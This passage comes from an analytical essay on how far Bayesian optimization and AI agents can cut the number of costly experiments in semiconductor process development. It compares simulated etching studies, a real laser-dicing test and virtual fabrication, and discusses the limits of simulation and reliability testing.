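Three algorithms then played the same game 100 times each. All used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They started from 32 random recipes, with no built-in information about etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the engineer. The researchers stopped most of the others at $105,000 but let one continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000.

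The algorithms did much better when the best engineer worked first, then handed over the results and a narrower range for each setting. After an early handover, the three algorithms beat the benchmark in 20%, 43% and 42% of attempts. At the best handover point, the best algorithm reached the target at a median total cost of $52,000, about half what the engineer had spent alone. Lam Research's slides on the study give a success rate of 99% for a later handover and 42% for the earliest.

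Handing over from engineers to algorithms even later raised the cost again. Engineers made quick progress at first but struggled to meet all six requirements together, and the algorithms were better at this fine-tuning. Engineers mostly changed one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many.

Halving the cost doesn't necessarily halve the time. At $1,000 per recipe and $1,000 per batch, the best engineer tested 84 recipes in 21 batches, but the algorithms tested only one recipe per batch. If the engineer and the algorithm had each spent half of the $52,000, they would have needed about 18 batches, only three fewer than the engineer alone. If each batch takes a day, however many recipes it contains, the partnership would cut the cost by half but the time by only about an eighth.

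Because the laboratory was simulated, it isn't clear how much of the saving would carry over to real wafers:

- Wafers, tools and measurements all vary in a real laboratory. Kanarik and colleagues used a simulation partly because this variation would have made the players hard to compare.
- They adjusted the simulator until it reproduced experimental results qualitatively. A summary of a talk about the study, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive".
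- The game covered a single etching step. On a real wafer, a recipe that makes a good hole can still cause trouble several steps later.
- The benchmark was one engineer's result in one game.

The study may also understate what AI can do now, because its algorithms began with no knowledge of plasma chemistry, whereas a current language model has been trained on a great deal of text about it. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that giving algorithms such knowledge would let engineers hand over to them sooner. But they also expect that engineers will always need new data close to each new target, where small interactions between settings matter most.

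### Tests since 2023

A later method needed only five tries at nearly the same etching task. In *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond*, Gu, Ying and colleagues (2025) compare this with 84 tries for a senior engineer and at least 20 for an engineer working with an algorithm. They took both figures from the earlier study.

The comparison is unfair because the five tries don't include the examples used to train the method's neural network, which must first learn to imitate the etching machine. Gu and colleagues generated these examples by computer. In a factory, collecting 79 new test results for training would be enough to cancel the saving over the senior engineer. The method would save more if the factory already had suitable data or could use the same network for many recipes.

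A test on a real machine showed no saving in wafers. In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025) automated the search for laser settings that cut a finished wafer into separate chips. The software chose 11 settings for three passes of the laser, and technicians ran the machine and measured the results.

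The software began with measurements under a microscope to save material. It added strength tests, which break at least ten chips per side for each recipe, only after finding a promising range. The search on production wafers still took about three weeks and four wafers, while an engineer normally takes two to four weeks and uses two or three wafers.

The software replaced most of the expert's work, and its best recipe cut 3.25 wafers an hour, compared with 3.01 for the expert's. When an engineer refined that recipe, the speed rose to 4.03. So automation produced a better recipe, but finding it took no less time, as Amdahl's law would predict when the machine and the measurements take up most of the work.

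| Study | Where it ran | Engineers alone | With AI | Link to a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanarik and colleagues | Simulation | $105,000 | $52,000, with an engineer going first | All work at Lam |
| Gu and colleagues | Simulation | 84 recipes | 5 recipes, plus training data | One works at Lam |
| Leeftink and colleagues | Real machine | 2–4 weeks, 2–3 wafers | About 3 weeks, 4 wafers | Four of seven work for the machine's maker |

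None of these results is fully independent of equipment makers. The dicing result is the most convincing, because it used real wafers and a supplier has little reason to report that its method saves no time. But dicing happens after the circuits are complete, and developing a transistor may offer more room for savings.

*Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* suggests that people can also reuse the results of an automated search. A person followed rules drawn from a search for the best way to deposit gallium oxide, a newer material, and had nearly matched the search's best result after 58 real deposition runs. That is still a lot of physical work to improve one property of a film by adjusting four settings.

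### AI agents and virtual fabrication

AI agents have also done well at parts of chip research that use only software. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts the rules for correcting mask patterns so that the intended shapes print on the wafer. With ten runs of a commercial program per case, it got smaller maximum errors than seven other methods. For chip layout, the agent in *ORFS-agent* (2025) can get better results than Bayesian optimization with fewer runs of the design software.

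Running software fewer times saves computing and engineers' time. It saves a tape-out only if the design also improves enough to avoid a fault that would otherwise have reached silicon. Likewise, a better mask correction saves wafers only if engineers need fewer test prints to confirm it.

*LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) comes closer to experimental work. It gave agents a simulated chemical reactor and asked them to work out the rules. The chemicals were invented, so the agents couldn't recall the answers. But a simulated reactor is much quicker and more consistent than a real one.

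Virtual fabrication, which simulates a sequence of manufacturing steps, could save more wafers. In the etching study, each simulated recipe took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores. But the study isn't evidence for Lam's claim that such software can replace thousands of test wafers, because its experiments ran in the simulator rather than a laboratory, and nobody counted how many real wafers the software could replace.

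Rapidus similarly claims that its AI models will use data from every wafer to raise yields sooner, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*. Ishimaru of Rapidus promises in a presentation that the company's AI design tools will cut design time to less than half. Better data could plausibly save wafers, because engineers can try a change on one wafer before applying it to the rest. But Rapidus is selling this service and hasn't started mass production.

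### How much fewer experiments would help

If AI does all the engineering instantly and reduces the number of experiments, the two gains multiply. The table's first results column uses the 79-day cycle with a hot lot, and the second uses the 2021 US labor share.

| Experiments still needed | Speed-up limit from time | Speed-up limit from cost |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Half | 3.1 | 5.8 |
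| A quarter | 6.2 | 11.7 |

The figures in the cost column are somewhat too high, because they assume that software and other non-labor costs fall with the number of wafers. AI would have to eliminate about 85% of the learning cycles for process development to go ten times as fast with hot lots. The simulated five-try result would be a saving of that size if the training data weren't counted, but the dicing test found no saving.

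Savings of this kind would also support a theta closer to zero, since they would mean better engineering can make up for fewer wafers. So far the evidence fits a moderate saving on individual steps better than either extreme. Experienced engineers already need fewer experiments, and it would be surprising if AI could never reduce the number further.

AI could also lead companies to run more experiments. When each one needs less of an engineer's time, companies may test ideas that previously weren't worth that time. Research would then go faster, but the physical share of its budget would rise.

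### What simulation can't replace

A simulator is least reliable where engineers have the least data, which is often where the research is newest. Kanarik and colleagues explain that a plasma involves too many microscopic interactions between the gas, the wafer and the reactor to list. Engineers must therefore calibrate their models with measurements, and few measurements exist for a new material. Most neural networks that predict etching results are limited to key parameters, according to *EPreNet*, a 2026 paper on predicting the shape of etched features.

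The dicing test shows that a prediction can fail even after many experiments. After testing 174 recipes on production wafers, Leeftink and colleagues used their statistical model to find a faster one. The model predicted the speed correctly, but only a test on a real wafer revealed that the recipe cracked the corners of 16% of the chips, above the 10% limit.

Engineers may need a very large sample to see even one rare defect. In 2025 a 16-nanometer magnetic memory from TSMC qualified for use in cars with fewer than one chip in a million failing after a million cycles. To be 95% confident of such a rate by direct testing, a manufacturer would have to test about three million chips without a failure. It can use a smaller sample if it knows how failures develop and can extrapolate from harsher tests. AI might improve that extrapolation, but it can't easily simulate a defect whose cause is unknown.

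Reliability tests take time even when there are plenty of chips. A common qualification test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Adding this test to the 79-day cycle would cut engineering's share of the time to 23% and lower the limit from 1.5 to 1.3. Most experiments don't need such a test, and engineers can work on the next version while it runs, but it can delay the final approval of a process or product. Raising the temperature shortens the test only up to a point, because too much heat causes failures that wouldn't happen in normal use.
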